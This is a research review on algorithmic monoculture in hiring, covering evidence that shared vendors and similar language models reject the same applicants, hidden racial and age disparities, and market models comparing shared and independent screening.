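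Toups and colleagues examined how much of the shared failure in commercial AI systems came from hard cases. In one of their datasets, ten people had judged the emotion shown in each image of a face. The systems were more likely to all fail on images that divided the judges, but they also all failed on some images where most or all of the judges agreed. The researchers calculated that for difficulty to account for the pattern across their datasets, about a quarter of cases would need a failure rate roughly 3.5 times the overall rate, which they considered extreme. They concluded that difficulty was only part of the explanation.

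They kept the simple baseline for their main results partly because difficulty depends on who is judging, and what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for a person. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Its estimates of excess agreement among language models shrank sharply when the baseline allowed for question difficulty, and some turned slightly negative. The paper also proves that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

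However, researchers usually have to infer difficulty from the models' own mistakes. Jo and colleagues trained 40 models of one type, random forests, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. When they analysed these models alone, the models seemed almost uncorrelated, because any case they all got wrong counted as hard. The correlation appeared only after the researchers added other types of model, which made different mistakes.

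The same circularity could arise in the case of Maya, who was rejected by ten employers that all bought their screening from one vendor. If an analyst treats the ten rejections as evidence that she is a weak applicant, they no longer look excessive. Checking whether she is weak requires evidence from outside the vendor's system, such as how well similar applicants perform once hired. Hiring records rarely contain this. The pymetrics study, for example, did not measure whether the games predicted performance at work, so it can show that rejections were correlated but not that the rejected applicants were good.

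### An early test of shared components

One way around the problem is to keep the people and the task the same and change only what the models share, as Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) did in *Picking on the Same Person*. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, had used the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues extended it to systems that share components, such as training data. Their "component-sharing hypothesis" was that sharing components makes outcomes more homogeneous, meaning that the same people or groups tend to get the bad results.

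One measure of homogenization divides the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if decisions were independent. A value of 1 means systemic failure is as common as independence predicts. If two employers each reject 40% of applicants and their decisions have a correlation of 0.5, 28% of applicants are rejected by both, compared with 16% under independence. The value is then 28 / 16, or 1.75.

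This ratio is easy to misread because it depends on how often the systems fail. With the same correlation of 0.5, two systems that each fail 5% of people have a ratio of 10.5, and two that each fail 90% have a ratio of about 1.06. Adding systems can also inflate the ratio, which would be about 3,800 for the ten employers with one shared model. It works best for comparing sets of similar size and accuracy that differ mainly in what their systems share.

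On standard datasets from fairness research, sharing training data reliably increased homogenization. The people and the task stayed the same, so real differences in merit cannot easily explain the increase. In tests with images and text, sharing a foundation model had mixed results, which depended heavily on how the researchers adapted the model to each task. These tests also measured failures across different tasks, whereas employers screening for similar jobs use models for much the same task. It is therefore still unclear how much a common foundation model would concentrate rejections in hiring.

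The study also measured homogenization between groups, using each group's average failure rate in place of individual outcomes. The effects were generally larger for individuals. To see how this can happen, suppose two systems each fail 200 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, and both fail the same people. The group measure is 1, because men and women have the same failure rate in both systems. The individual measure is 0.40 / 0.16, or 2.5.

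## Do systems in use reject the same people everywhere?

The pymetrics records can be used to test this in hiring because each applicant kept the same identification number across all of the company's clients. Bommasani and colleagues obtained 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, covering December 2018 to December 2022. At least half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion, and the jobs ranged from warehouse work to financial analysis. The data agreement let pymetrics remove confidential information from the paper but not veto its findings.

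Of these people, 84% applied to only one position, so their results cannot show repeated rejection. The evidence for that comes from the other 534,000, most of whom applied to two positions.

On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of a position's applicants. Each position attracted about 2,400 applications, too many for recruiters to read, so the researchers counted "do not recommend" as a rejection. They could not see whom the employers interviewed or hired. Some employers received results in three or five tiers instead of two, so the cut-off may have mattered less at some than at others.

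### Rejected by every model

To compute the independence baseline, the researchers multiplied the rejection rates of the positions each person had applied to, then averaged the results over everyone who had made the same number of applications. Someone who applied to positions with rejection rates of 20% and 60% contributes 12%, and someone who applied to two positions with rejection rates of 40% contributes 16%. If these were the only two applicants, the baseline would be 14%.

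The observed rate of systemic rejection was above the baseline for every number of applications. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% received none. For a rough comparison, if every position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, those figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%.

Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% who failed everywhere amount to about 21 people. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people, about 3,600 of whom received no recommendation.

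Extra applications also helped less than they would have if decisions were independent. The share of applicants rejected everywhere fell from 10% to 4% over six more applications, or by about 14% with each one. With independent decisions and a 41.8% rejection rate, it would have fallen by 58% with each one.

These rates are hard to interpret because they count positions rather than employers, and pymetrics used only 555 models for the 1,746 positions. Some people may have received the same score several times because one company used one model for several jobs, which is a different problem from many employers sharing a vendor.

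Applicants also decide when to stop applying, which can raise the observed share of applicants rejected everywhere even if all decisions are independent. Suppose every position rejects 40% of applicants, and people apply to a second position only if the first rejects them. Everyone with two applications was rejected the first time, so 40% of them are rejected both times, compared with a baseline of 16% (40% of 40%). Real applicants don't follow this rule strictly, but people who find work tend to stop looking.

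### Employers that did not share a vendor

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on hiring that did not run through a single vendor. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to jobs at 108 large companies. They randomised the applicants' characteristics to measure discrimination, and generally did not send identical résumés to different jobs. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treated résumés as one applicant's if they matched on name, race, gender, whether the applicant was over 40, and a few other details such as club memberships. They then counted how often no employer contacted an applicant.

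| Applications | Fictitious applicants | No contact, if employers decide independently | No contact, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The observed rates are close to those expected if employers decided independently, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.69). For two applications, the gap between 57.7% and 58.2% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.03 between employers' decisions. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess rejection at pymetrics may be distinctive to centralised algorithmic assessment.

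The comparison supports this less strongly than it seems to. The experimenters designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, so employers had little difference in merit to agree on. Among real applicants, that agreement raises systemic rejection. The résumés treated as one applicant's also differed from one another, whereas a pymetrics applicant's stored game results were the same for every model. And fictitious applicants, unlike real ones, don't stop applying when they find a job. The experiment shows that the baseline works when applicants are nearly interchangeable, but it can't show how often ordinary employers reject the same real person.

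Employers can share a prejudice even when their rejections closely fit what independence predicts. In the experiment, distinctively Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Suppose every employer rejected 75% of applicants with white names and 77.1% of those with Black names, and the two groups were the same size. After ten applications, 6.53% of applicants would have heard from nobody, compared with the 6.47% expected under independence. A test on a few hundred applicants would miss a difference that small, even though every employer had discriminated against the same group.

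The two datasets also differ in more ordinary ways. Employers contacted about a quarter of the fictitious applicants, while pymetrics recommended more than half of its real ones. The experiment covered entry-level jobs in the United States, while pymetrics screened people worldwide for jobs up to director level. Some of the 108 companies probably also used screening algorithms, though not all from the same vendor.

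### Would applying more widely have helped?

A pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same game results, so the company could run its models on people who had never applied for the relevant jobs. Bommasani and colleagues asked it to do this for 1,000 randomly chosen applicants and obtained results for 939 of them on 495 models. All 939 received recommendations, and the least successful person received 52, from about 11% of the models.

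Nobody applies to 495 kinds of job, so the researchers also simulated a narrower search. For each person, they started with the models that had actually assessed that person and added every model that shared at least one applicant with them. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew a fixed number of models at random from each person's set and counted the people whom all of those models rejected. If the models had rejected people independently, the rate of systemic rejection would have fallen below 0.1% with ten models, but in the simulation it took 25.

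This is better evidence of correlation than the raw rejection rates. The researchers, not the applicants, decided how many models would assess each person, so applicants who stopped applying could not affect the result. They also drew different models each time, so reuse of one model for several jobs cannot explain the correlation.

The figure of 25 is an average, and the least successful people would need more. If the least successful person tried ten models drawn at random from all 495, the chance of ten rejections would be about 33%. With 25 models, the chance of being rejected by all of them would still be about 6%. The 52 models that recommended this person may also have been for jobs in another country or an unsuitable line of work. Even a suitable recommendation only gives an applicant a chance of being considered by a recruiter.

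Sharing whole models explains little of the correlation. Although 42 models served more than one company, very few people applied to two employers that used the same one. The reuse of stored game results probably matters more, since all positions had 12 games in common. If Maya was ill on the day she played, every model that assessed her over the following months would have judged her on that day's performance.

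The way pymetrics trained its models may have added to the correlation. Every model compared an employer's staff with people from the same database, so models for different jobs may have learned to give similar results low scores.

Some of the correlation may also reflect merit, which the study did not measure. Comparing people's outcomes before and after they replayed the games would at least show how much of the correlation depended on how they played on a single day.

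### Racial gaps that pooled figures hide

The researchers' finding on race is separate, because a position can favour one group whether or not its applicants are rejected elsewhere. An earlier analysis published by pymetrics pooled applications across employers and found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, which is above the four-fifths (0.80) threshold.

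They then examined each position separately, leaving out those with too few applicants who had reported their race. Of the 772 positions they could assess for Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) showed adverse impact. This count is corrected for the number of tests, because testing hundreds of positions will turn up some large gaps by chance. Without the correction, the count is 136.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
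|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if selected at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) says 26% of Black applicants were affected, but that figure is the share of their applications. It is much higher than 10.6% because the affected positions attracted more Black applicants than most. This may be partly because a gap is easier to confirm statistically where many people apply.

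Pooling can hide such gaps in two ways. First, gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, as in the example of the doctors and nurses. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told Smith (2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*) that the team found roughly this pattern.

However, only four positions in the data showed adverse impact against white applicants, so gaps in opposite directions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Most positions had smaller gaps or none that the researchers could confirm, and averaging them with the worst positions also kept the pooled ratio above 0.8.

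The cause of the disparities is unknown. The games don't ask about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model it built. Bana guesses that some of the behaviour the games record acts as a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having people pop balloons, and she pointed out that risk may look very different to someone living near the poverty line. The models were also trained to recognise employers' existing staff, who may not have been very diverse.

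Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers who conducted the study, says that the tools "increase racial bias". The study doesn't establish this, because it has no record of what the same employers would have done without the tools. Bana herself told Smith that the paper contains no causal evidence. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

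About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the people and positions affected. Complete data could show wider or narrower gaps, depending on how the people who didn't answer differ from those who did.

A later field study also found disparities that were hidden in pooled figures. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited a public employment agency in Barcelona, using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022. Agency staff searched for candidates on a commercial platform and drew up shortlists for employers. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, an impact ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.76. Women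 were at no disadvantage in part-time jobs or jobs paying less than €15,000.

The Barcelona data do not include candidates' skills or experience, and Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effect of the platform from that of the staff who used it. The audit also did not measure whether the agency repeatedly passed over the same people. It supports the point about pooling but not the finding of systemic rejection. The pymetrics study remains the main field evidence for that finding.

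### Shared errors across competing vendors

All the models in the pymetrics records came from one company, and competing companies' systems might fail different people. Toups and colleagues tested this in 2023 on commercial AI systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The systems, which dated from 2020 to 2022, recognised spoken commands, identified emotions in photographs of faces, or judged whether a text was positive or negative. For each task the researchers compared three companies' systems, using eleven datasets in all.

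Unlike hiring records, these datasets came with correct answers, so the researchers could count errors instead of rejections that might have been deserved. However, misreading a photograph is less serious than costing someone a job.

On all eleven datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of speech recordings, their error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. With independent errors, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. If the best system misunderstood someone, switching to a competitor would usually have helped less than the competitor's overall accuracy suggested.

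Improving the systems did little for the cases that every system got wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon reduced its error rate on one dataset of texts by 2.5%. Among the texts that both competitors got wrong, it corrected 78 errors but made 78 new ones, so the number of shared failures did not change. Across all the improvements studied, cases that both competitors got wrong made up 27% of the errors a company could have fixed but only 10% of those it did fix. Some of this gap would be expected if shared failures tend to be harder cases. Still, average accuracy can rise without much benefit to the people whom every system fails, who most need the improvement.

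In the comparison of two medical models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, how often both models failed on the same image varied with skin colour. They failed together 8.2 percentage points more often for the darkest skin than they would if their errors were independent, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest. The dermatologists' shared failures did not vary significantly with skin colour. This difference may be particular to these two models and two doctors, but comparing each model's error rates alone would not have revealed it.

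## Do different language models reject the same people?

The pymetrics models that Bommasani and colleagues studied all came from one vendor. Employers can now also screen résumés with large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots. Dozens of companies make these models, so each of Maya's ten employers could use one from a different company. But tests suggest that different companies' models still tend to reject the same people, though less uniformly than one shared model would.

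### How often do models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on a second set of 14,042. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On the first set, where most questions had ten options, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they were chosen at random. On the second set, with four options per question, the figures were 60% and 33%.

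Two models can be expected to share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. Still, one pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between them. Buyers therefore can't always tell from the makers' names whether two products really differ.

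In a test closer to hiring, 20 models from five companies rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs and measured each model's error as the difference between its rating and theirs. The errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates the true correlation, because any mistake in a human rating adds the same error to both models.

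The researchers also estimated what makes two models' errors more alike. The first two columns of this table show changes in the share of matching wrong answers, and the third shows changes in correlation.

| | 349 models, questions | 71 models, questions | 20 models, résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.02 (may be chance) |
| Same base architecture | +0.08 | not tested | not tested |
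| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.09 |

On résumés, it made little difference whether two models came from the same company, but more accurate models made more similar errors. Employers that each look for the most accurate model may therefore end up making the same mistakes. Some of the link between accuracy and similar errors may come from the questions, since those that accurate models still get wrong are likely to have a very tempting wrong answer or a faulty answer key.

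### A simulated job market

The same study simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of the 60 applicants for the same job. If 20 firms all use one model, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If each firm ranks applicants at random, the expected share is 0.3%. When the firms used 20 different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Most of the applicants whom a single model would have shut out therefore got an interview somewhere, but the models' rejections still overlapped much more than independent rejections would. The share shut out was only somewhat higher when firms all used models from one company, or the newest model from each company, than when they picked models at random.

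Some of these rejections were probably deserved. The résumés came from three fields (general IT, web development, and consulting or finance), so some applicants were competing for a job outside their own field.

### Ten models before and after post-training

Developers first train a language model to continue text, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers its makers want. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested whether post-training makes hiring decisions more alike. It compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models from ten makers, including Google, IBM, Alibaba and Mistral.

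For each of 76 occupations, the study generated ten vacancies, each with two competing profiles, using real data about vacancies and careers. One profile stayed fixed, while the other appeared in eight versions with the same job title, degree and skills. Its name signalled a Black or white man or woman, and its graduation year signalled an age under 35 or over 45. Each model chose one of the two candidates for an interview, repeating the choice 20 times for each version, ten times with the profiles in each order.

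Bone and colleagues counted a model as rejecting a profile if it chose that profile in fewer than half of the trials. They called a profile systemically rejected if at least nine of the ten models rejected it, a slightly looser standard than rejection by all ten. The systemic rejection rate was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones. If ten models each rejected half the profiles independently, the rate would be about 1.1%.

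The increase partly reflects how badly the base models did the task. A model that always picks the first profile chooses each profile in exactly half the trials, which doesn't count as rejection. A model that answers at random rarely agrees with nine others. Employers are unlikely to use base models for screening, so the 17.3% is more relevant to hiring than the threefold rise.

### Shared bias or shared judgment?

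Bone and colleagues separated two kinds of agreement between models. To measure shared bias, they subtracted the rate at which a model chose the young white man from the rate at which it chose each of the other seven versions of the same profile. Because the listed qualifications were identical, only the name and graduation year could explain a consistent difference. They then checked whether the differences followed the same pattern across models.

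To measure the remaining agreement, the researchers averaged each model's choices over all eight versions, which cancels out the effect of the changing name and age. They then checked whether two models favoured the same profiles across the 760 vacancies. After post-training, the average correlation between two models rose by 0.38 on this measure and by 0.09 on the bias measure.

Most of the added agreement seems to reflect qualifications. Bone and colleagues measured how closely each profile's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy. These matches explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models' choices, while race, gender and age explained about 1.5% in both. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) supports this reading for larger models. Given two résumés with different relevant qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4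 chose the better-qualified candidate 96% of the time, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more than 90% of the time. If two models each choose the better-qualified candidate 95% of the time, they must agree in at least 90% of cases.

However, a match in wording is only a rough guide to who would do the job better, and most of the variation remains unexplained. The larger measure may also include some bias, because the fixed profile's name and graduation year never changed within a pair. If every model marks down older people, they will all tend to favour whoever is competing against a 57-year-old, and averaging over the eight versions doesn't remove that effect.

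### Why does age drive the inequality?

Among the post-trained models, systemic rejection ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight demographic groups. It averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. All ten models chose older applicants less often, by 1 to 13 percentage points. Post-training made this gap worse in eight of the ten, and the average change across all ten was 3.6 points against older applicants.

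The models that showed any preference by race or gender favored Black and female applicants. Post-training had less consistent effects on these preferences, and two models accounted for nearly all of the average shift in racial preference.

Because the models all have the same direction of age bias, an older applicant can't avoid it by applying elsewhere. The models also rate qualifications similarly, which makes the problem worse because the same people are borderline cases for every model, and a small penalty can get them rejected everywhere.

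Post-training increased inequality between groups in absolute terms but reduced it in relative terms. Among base models, the group rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3%. With post-training, the gap between the worst-off and best-off groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio of their rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

It is also unclear what the models were reacting to. Since only the graduation year changed, an older applicant had the same job title and skills as a younger one despite graduating at least ten years earlier. A model might treat this as a sign of a slow career. Real older applicants can usually show more experience, which may or may not help them.

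### How much does this reveal about real hiring?

A forced choice between two profiles always rejects one of them, whereas a real employer could interview both or neither. Bone and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10. Older applicants again did worse, but systemic rejection among the post-trained models was now between 47% and 55%, depending on the group. The age pattern is therefore more reliable than the 17.3% figure. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) likewise includes the choice between a shortlist, a score and a comparison in what an audit has to test.

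The ten models also judged each profile against the same rival for the same vacancy, so a profile could lose ten times to one stronger candidate. Maya's situation is very different because she applied for ten jobs and presumably faced different competitors at each. The simulated firms in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also shared a single job description. Keeping everything else the same isolates the effect of the models, but real jobs and applicant pools vary, which should make rejections less concentrated.

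*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market run by language models, in which prices, capacities and ratings responded to the models' choices. It found extreme agreement among the models on the first day. Whether that agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions.

Another limitation is that Bone and colleagues chose models small enough to fit on a single graphics processor, with 14 to 35 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The strongest commercial models are probably much larger, and their makers don't release base versions, so outsiders can't repeat the before-and-after comparison on them.

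### Larger commercial models

For *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek score 50 real CVs for each of ten jobs. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are no longer the newest. On average, two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.92. If scores follow a bell curve and two employers using different models each reject the lower half, about 44% of candidates would be rejected by both, compared with 25% if the rankings were unrelated. The agreement may be higher than usual because half the CVs for each job were strong matches and half were only moderate ones.

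The screening models also shared a bias that has little to do with merit. Pagan and colleagues had eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates. All nine screening models tended to mark down letters from two small models that people can run free on their own computers. In the worst combination, where strong candidates used one of these small models and weaker candidates used a better one, about two of the 25 strong candidates lost their place on the shortlist because of the letter. An applicant who can't afford a better model could face this disadvantage at every employer.

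Models from different makers also tend to favour the same race and gender. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models from eight makers on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. The one model from 2023 favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear preference. Most of the later models also favoured women. The experiment kept age the same within each pair, so it can't confirm the finding about older applicants.

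Other tests found more disagreement. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three OpenAI models gave differing final judgments on 39% of résumés, and one scored more generously than the others. Models can rank people in much the same order and still disagree about who is good enough. That disagreement helps borderline applicants if employers accept everyone above a fixed score, but not if each employer takes the top 20.

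Employers can also use the same model in different ways. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao, 2026) compared a single judgment by one model with a procedure involving two AI agents. On 191 borderline applications, the two-agent procedure raised the pass rate from 4.5% to 26.2% with GPT-5.5 and from 6.5% to 16.1% with Claude Opus 4.7. Across all 600 applications, the two-agent procedure also rejected some that the single judgment had passed. Some of these differences reflected unstable decisions, since applications that passed only with two agents were less likely to pass again in a repeat, most clearly with GPT-5.5.

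### Shared errors outside hiring

Tasks with known answers show more clearly whether models share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated judges are worth is

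n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different makers shared errors about as much as three Google models did. A leading model and a small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. Employers could therefore get somewhat more independent decisions by using models of very different ability, but the weaker models would make more mistakes.

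Even when models often share errors, they may rarely all fail at once. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. An applicant who needs only one acceptance is therefore better off than we would expect from the 87% figure alone.

Models can still all fail together more often than comparisons between pairs of models suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations.

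People seem to share fewer errors than language models do, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Algorithms built for the same institution can also disagree substantially. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes two models that predicted college admissions equally well. The only difference was that one had an extra year of training data, but they put 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the score range.

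### Does post-training cause the agreement?

Post-training makes a single model's answers less varied. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from two versions of the same Qwen model. The base version averaged 9.3 distinct answers per question, and the post-trained version averaged 3.6.

The sameness may begin before post-training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trained a base model on about 1,000 example answers that included some metaphors but none about time. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model still often compared it to a river. It didn't learn to compare time to a sandwich from one added example, but it did after five to seven repetitions. The researchers conclude that post-training mostly reveals and strengthens preferences that the base model already has.

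Similarity in open-ended writing is hard to measure. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same prompt will look alike even if they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed the similarity threshold that an earlier study had used as evidence of convergence. Some excess similarity remained after Schaeffer and colleagues accounted for this.

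In hiring decisions, the evidence points to supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Bone and colleagues could examine each stage separately for one model, Olmo. Its penalty for older applicants rose from 5 to 10 percentage points during supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed afterwards. Its ability to match qualifications to jobs also improved most during this stage. Hossain and colleagues found that a later kind of training, which rewards a model for good answers, slightly reduced the correlation between the errors of three small models. Those models had already been through instruction training, so this result doesn't conflict with the one for Olmo.

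Bone and colleagues suggest that companies could make their models less alike by creating their own post-training data instead of using the same public datasets. This may help with the age penalty if it comes from fine-tuning examples. But if Fortier and colleagues are right, and their findings about metaphors carry over to hiring, models would still share whatever preferences they learned before post-training.

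## If the number of places is fixed, does a shared model do harm?

Whether someone finds work depends on the combined decisions of many employers, so Bommasani and colleagues warn that a shared vendor may shut some applicants out of the labour market. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this, arguing that applicants mainly want a job and that sharing a model doesn't change how many jobs there are.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to ten employers, and each employer screens out 40% of them and has 40 jobs to fill. With one shared model, the same 600 people pass every screen, and 400 of them get jobs. With independent screens, almost all 1,000 pass at least one, but there are still only 400 jobs, so 600 people end up without a job in either case.

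A shared ranking doesn't stop the runner-up from finding work either. Once one firm has hired the top candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up. More people would miss out under monoculture if every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed mark, whatever the other firms did. But Hedden and Raghavan reply that this is only because polyculture would then have more jobs.

They illustrate the argument with an example in which Ana, Ben and Carl apply to two firms with one job each. Firm 1 hires before Firm 2, and every ranking of the three candidates is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and Carl gets no job in the two that put him last. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. Carl gets no job if Firm 1 ranks Ana first (two of its six rankings) and Firm 2 ranks Ben above Carl (three of its six), which gives six combinations.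 He also gets no job if Firm 1 ranks Ben first and Firm 2 ranks Ana above Carl, which gives six more. The total is 12 of 36, so his chance of getting no job is one third in both cases.

Real rankings have some connection to merit, and real applicants care which firm they join. A fuller model has to include both.

### A job market with one cutoff

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a job market in which each applicant has a true value v. All firms prefer applicants with higher values, but they see only a score equal to v plus a random error X. Under monoculture, every firm sees the same score for an applicant, while under polyculture each firm's score has its own independent error. Applicants' preferences among the firms are random, all firms have the same number of jobs, and there are fewer jobs than applicants.

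The model assumes that the market reaches a stable matching, in which no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to what they have. In this setting, that means all firms use the same cutoff. Each makes an offer to everyone who scores above it, applicants accept the offer they like best, and the cutoff settles at the level that exactly fills the jobs. An applicant gets a job if

- under monoculture, v + X > P_mono
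- under polyculture, v + max(X₁, …, X_m) > P_poly

Here m is the number of firms, and P_mono and P_poly are the two cutoffs. Under polyculture, only an applicant's best score needs to be above the cutoff.

Under polyculture, applicants have several chances to score well, so more of them would pass the same cutoff. Because the number of places is fixed, the cutoff must be higher than it is with a shared model. Suppose ten firms together have jobs for half of the applicants, all applicants are equally good, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

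| | One shared score | Ten independent scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Applicants who get an offer from a given firm | 50% | 6.7% |
| Applicants with at least one offer | 50% | 50% |
| Applicants who get a job at their favourite firm | 50% | 6.7% |

The shared score gives half of the applicants ten offers each and the other half none. Anyone with ten offers can choose, so everyone who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm. With independent scores, most of the successful applicants have one or two offers, and only about 13% of them get their favourite firm.

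Peng and Garg prove that monoculture gives every applicant at least as good a chance of their first choice, provided the shared score is as accurate as the independent ones. Fewer applicants can get their first choice if many want the same firm. But in simulations where applicants' preferences overlapped, those who found work still got jobs higher on their lists, on average, under monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan add that successful candidates with several offers may be able to bargain for higher pay, though it is unclear how much this helps unemployed people.

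A shared score can benefit applicants as a whole but worsen the prospects of some. Peng and Garg show that some strong applicants have a better chance of getting their first choice under monoculture but a worse chance of getting any job. Which system these applicants should prefer depends partly on how much risk they can bear.

### Do extra applications help?

In the ten-firm example, suppose one applicant can apply to only some of the firms, while everyone else applies to all ten. Under polyculture, this person's chance of a job is 6.7% with one application, 29% with five and 50% with ten. Under monoculture, it is 50% even with a single application to a favourite firm, because every firm sees the same score.

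Peng and Garg prove this in general and treat it as an advantage of monoculture. Applying to a US college could cost as much as $100 in 2022–23, and they cite figures from the Common Application, a shared admissions form, showing that students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. Under polyculture, some places go to people who could afford more applications. This also hurts colleges, because it makes strong applicants harder to distinguish from persistent ones.

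However, monoculture removes this advantage by making persistence useless. Someone with an undeservedly low score can't correct the mistake by applying elsewhere. The pymetrics applicants could, to a limited extent. Whether monoculture is better overall depends on how often the score is wrong, and about whom.

### When independent judgments find the best people

In one of Peng and Garg's simulations, applicants' true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, scores can be wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction, and there are jobs for 500 of 1,000 people. If all the firms share one model, an applicant with a value of 0.8 has an 80% chance of a job, and one with a value of 0.2 has a 20% chance. If 25 firms judge independently, those chances become nearly 100% and zero.

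In both systems, 500 people have no job. Under monoculture, about 125 of them are from the better half of the applicants, and 125 weaker applicants have jobs instead. With 25 independent firms, about 14 of the people without a job are from the better half. Even if the shared score were five times as accurate, with errors of at most 0.1, about 25 people from the better half would still have no job.

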